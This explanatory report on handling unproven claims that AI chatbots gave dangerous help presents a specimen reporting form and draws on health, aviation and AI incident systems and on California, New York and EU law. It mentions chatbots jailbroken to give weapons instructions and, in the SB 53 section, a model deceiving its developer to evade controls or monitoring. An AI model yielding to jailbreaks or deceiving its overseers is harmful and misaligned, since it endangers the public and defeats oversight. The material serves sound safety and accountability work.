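A developer, evaluator or newsroom could use this form for reporting a claim that a model gave dangerous help. The answers are ones the author of the invented nerve-agent post might give. An asterisk marks a required field, but "unknown" is always acceptable.

| Field | Specimen answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone come to harm, or is anyone in danger now?* | No | If yes, the reporter should call the emergency services first |
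| Contact details (a pseudonym is fine) | An email address | The recipient can ask questions, but a frightened reporter can leave this blank |
| How do you know about this, and do you have any stake in it? | "I typed the question. Nobody paid me." | Separates first-hand accounts from hearsay, and suggests what to check |
| Product, model and version* | "The company's phone app, version unknown" | A developer can't investigate "a chatbot" |
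| Date, time and country* | "June 3, about 9 p.m., Canada" | Narrows the search of the logs, and identifies the version and the local law |
| Account type and settings | "Free account, memory on" | Settings can change an answer, and some accounts have fewer safeguards |
| Share link or conversation ID (never a password) | "I have a link and can send it privately" | The quickest way to find the developer's own record |
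| Subject, chosen from a list* | Chemical weapons | Sends the report to the right specialist without any detail |
| What happened, in general terms?* | "It gave me numbered steps for making a nerve agent." | Shows what to look for. The reporter should leave out the prompt, ingredients and quantities |
| What should the model have done? | "Refused" | The developer may have meant to allow the answer |
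| Did you use a jailbreak? | "No, I just asked" | An ordinary request and a jailbreak need different fixes |
| How many times did you try, and what happened? | "Three times. It refused twice." | Gives a rough success rate, and warns the recipient that one rerun may fail |
| Does it work on other models? | "I haven't tried" | Identifies who else needs a warning. The form should tell people not to go and test |
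| What evidence do you have? | "The whole chat, not attached" | The recipient can arrange a secure transfer, and can forward the form safely |
| Has anyone checked the answer? | "No" | Separates a frightening answer from one that an expert thinks would work |
| Is this public, or will it be soon?* | "I posted about it yesterday, without the steps" | Publicity shortens the time available for a fix |
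| Who may see this report, and do you want credit? | "The developer and CERT/CC. Use my username." | Avoids a second round of permissions if other companies need to know |

The form doesn't ask whether the reporter used AI to write the report, because people who reported flaws to the curl project soon stopped admitting it.

The recipient should reply with a case number and the date of the next update, then keep a short record of the claim's status: received, confirmed, disputed, duplicate or closed. The record should include the date of each change, the reason for it and the name of the person who decided it. Then if the reporter sends the link after the developer has closed the nerve-agent case, for example, someone can reopen the case.

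## Lessons from incident reporting in health, aviation and AI

Anyone who invites reports of dangerous AI answers will receive many that they can't prove. Health and aviation authorities have dealt with the same problem for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) follows up rumours of outbreaks, a US register collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects, and NASA runs a confidential service for pilots to report mistakes.

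### Outbreak rumours

WHO staff use software to search news reports, social media and official websites for signs of an outbreak, then discard duplicates and obvious errors. If a rumour could point to an international emergency, Article 10 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* requires the organisation to ask the country concerned to verify it. The country has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledgement and share any information it has. WHO can keep its source's name confidential for a good reason. If the country declines WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

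The International Health Regulations apply to 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The amended text published by the Council of the European Union requires a country to notify WHO of an event in its own territory within 24 hours of assessing it as a possible international emergency.

In the late 2010s, WHO investigated fewer than one in 200 of the outbreak rumours it picked up. About 7,000 signals a month led to roughly 300 follow-ups, 30 investigations and 10 full risk assessments. These figures count WHO's work, not confirmed outbreaks, so the share of signals that turned out to be real is harder to establish.

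The system's main weakness is that WHO depends on the government it is questioning for information. In September 2019, WHO heard unofficially that someone in Dar es Salaam had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola cases, but did not share detailed test results or send samples abroad for a second test. WHO could only state publicly what it had not received. In January 2020, it passed on the finding of Chinese investigators that there was "no clear evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Six days later, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

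A developer's denial raises the same problem when nobody else can see the logs. But developers have no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline, and CERT/CC waited weeks for most of them to comment on its 2025 jailbreak notice. A developer could promise to send a first reply within a day, even if only to say whether it had found the conversation. Anyone who repeats a denial should also say whether an outsider has checked it.

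### Vaccine side effects

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, accepts reports from anyone. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain events even if they doubt that the vaccine was responsible. VAERS received around 50,000 reports a year before the Covid-19 pandemic and more than ten times as many in 2021.

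Staff label the symptoms in each report with standard terms and request medical records for serious cases. Analysts then look for symptoms that turn up unusually often with one vaccine. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of this vaccine's reports that mention the symptom) / (share of other vaccines' reports that mention it).

Suppose 40 of a vaccine's 2,000 reports mention a blocked bowel, compared with 100 of 50,000 reports for other vaccines. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 10. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. They then test the suspected link with other data, such as medical records that let them compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

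The ratio can detect a problem even if no individual report has been confirmed, but it can also miss a problem. If publicity brings in another 18,000 reports about sore arms for the same vaccine, the share that mention a blocked bowel drops to 0.2%, the ratio falls to 1, and the signal disappears. A developer could compare complaints about two versions of a model in this way, but a viral post could distort the result just as easily.

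A report of illness after a vaccine does not show that the vaccine caused it. If 10 million people with a 1% yearly risk of death receive a harmless vaccine, about 1,900 will die within a week anyway. The US reporting system, VAERS, has no count of unvaccinated people who fell ill, and many real side effects go unreported, so the number of reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm either. Similarly, chatbots are now so common that many people arrested for making a weapon will have used one, whether or not it helped.

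People have often ignored these limits. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson cited more than 3,300 reports of deaths after Covid vaccination to suggest that the vaccines were dangerous. Doctors had to report such deaths whatever the cause, so a high count was inevitable. Years earlier, the anaesthetist James Laidler had reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff removed it only after they contacted him and he agreed.

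But a few reports can justify quick action. In April 2021, US officials recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among nearly 7 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. The pause was worthwhile partly because people could still get other vaccines. Similarly, a temporary filter on a chatbot would disrupt users less than withdrawing the model.

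### Grading cause and effect

Drug-safety specialists often judge a single case using six categories developed by WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The last column of this table adapts them to a claim that a chatbot's answer led someone to do something harmful.

| Category | Evidence about a medicine | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the illness, and it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. If necessary, a second dose brought it back | A log contains the answer, the person followed it, and nothing else explains what they did |
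| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely | A log or full transcript contains the answer, and another source is unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could explain the illness | The person consulted the chatbot first but also had other sources |
| Unlikely | The timing is a poor fit and there is another plausible cause | The person had the plan before using the chatbot |
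| Conditional | More data are needed or under review | The developer is still searching its logs |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The account is vague and no record survives |

The bromide poisoning involves two causal links that deserve different grades. The link between bromide and the man's illness is at least probable, given his blood test and recovery. The link between ChatGPT and his decision to take bromide is only possible, because he had also been reading about salt and could have found bromide elsewhere. His chat history could raise this second grade to probable.

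These categories need an event to explain. The invented nerve-agent post doesn't describe one, so a triager should grade its five assertions instead.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such near misses, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

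NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year. Each one goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker submits a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Experienced aviation analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more information, and alert the FAA or others to any urgent hazard.
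3. They send the strip back as dated proof that the person filed a report, and remove names and other identifying details from their own copy.
4. They combine reports of the same event and add a selection to a public database.

The FAA will usually waive the penalty for breaking a rule if the person broke it unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, a lack of competence, or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA can still record the violation.

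This arrangement encourages people to describe mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. But once NASA has returned the strip, investigators can't call the pilot again or compare the report with the aircraft's recorded data. Some people also file mainly for the protection, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens.

A public report can also be misread or ignored. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, pilots filed several reports about the aircraft, including a complaint that its manual was badly inadequate. A second MAX crashed in March 2019. Journalists then found two reports of the plane's nose dropping unexpectedly, which resembled the fault behind the crashes. These pilots had probably encountered something else, because their autopilot was on and the software responsible for the crashes works only when it is off.

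A similar service for AI could help people who hesitate to report a dangerous answer because their request broke the developer's rules. The service would have to be adapted, because an investigator needs the account and the time of the conversation to find the log. Before it removed the reporter's identity, it would have to ask the developer to preserve and check the log. The developer might recognise the user from that request, so the developer would also have to extend safe harbour to ordinary users who promptly report an unexpected answer.

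### AI incident databases

Public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on press coverage but differ in how they treat it. The AI Incident Database files news articles, which it calls reports, under numbered incidents. Its editors include near misses and alleged harms, so many titles contain "Reportedly".

The NBC test is incident 1238, "OpenAI ChatGPT Models Reportedly Jailbroken to Provide Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons Instructions". The only article filed under it is NBC News's own, which the database reproduces in full, so readers can check the title against the story. The title mentions only ChatGPT models, but the two models that complied most often were downloadable ones that ChatGPT did not use. The word "reportedly" also obscures that the reporters ran the test themselves and counted the results.

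The article is report 6279. If report and incident numbers both run in order, the database held about five articles per incident at that point, and someone who counted articles as incidents would overstate the number of incidents about fivefold.

The OECD's monitor uses AI to write its summaries and explain its labels. Its page on The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 story about ChatGPT lists "Physical (death)" and "Physical (injury)" as types of harm but does not name anyone who was hurt. A researcher who searched the monitor for deaths involving AI could count this entry as a death.

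The July story also shows how much a total depends on the unit being counted. The counts in the table cover only the Journal's article and the six retellings already mentioned.

| What a collection counts | Total for the July story |
|---|---|
| Investigations | 1 |
| Articles | At least 7 |
| Users who asked about weapons or poisons | Hundreds |
| Users who got step-by-step guides | Some, but no published figure |
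| People known to have been hurt | 0 |

A program that groups articles by their wording could split one story into several entries, especially when retellings are in different languages or disagree about the facts. Sending one report to several organisations, as FLARE-AI allows, can create more duplicates. To prevent circular reporting, each entry should identify the original source and link to other entries based on the same source.

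Incident reporting systems can also easily miss security cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system. A jailbreak that produces a poison recipe could be classified as a security incident or not.

### California's SB 53

Some developers must now report incidents by law, but this duty rarely covers a dangerous answer that has not hurt anyone. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

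The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

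Only the last does not require harm, and it covers deception of the developer, not help given to a user. The nerve-agent post would therefore not qualify even if all five of its assertions were true. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon can be part of what the law calls a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage), but the risk becomes an incident only when harm follows.

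The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in "a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model." This writes the "already public" argument into law, but a developer can support it only with a source such as a textbook, not with a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with other models would not meet that test by itself.

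Members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law requires the form to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form need not ask which model was involved. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Both kinds are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying anyone.

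Another part of the law may matter more for unproven claims. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that publicly dismissed a claim after its own tests had confirmed it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

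The other protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't mention journalists, so it would not protect someone who took the same information only to The Wall Street Journal.

In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack that summer, which was much more serious than a screenshot. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the narrower approach a mistake.

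### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its reporting duty does not yet apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

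The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as California does, so a claim without harm would not qualify in New York either. But developers will have only 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The public will also be able to report incidents, and the office in charge can consider additional reporting requirements.

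### The EU's serious-incident rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

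The Act defines a serious incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). One person's injury can be enough, so the bromide poisoning could be reportable if it happened in the EU today, though it would fall far short of California's threshold.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of complying, sets the deadlines for a first report:

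| Consequence | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, so an unproven claim can trigger the duty when someone has been hurt. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. One of them could find the nerve-agent post this way but still have nothing to report, because the code asks for data on "near misses" (events that could have become serious incidents) only as part of a report on a related serious incident.

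The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may encourage candour, but it is a much weaker promise than the FAA's. In addition, act legal doubts that anyone can yet know whether the Commission's position will hold in practice.

Article 73 sets a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU has postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. An ordinary chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.
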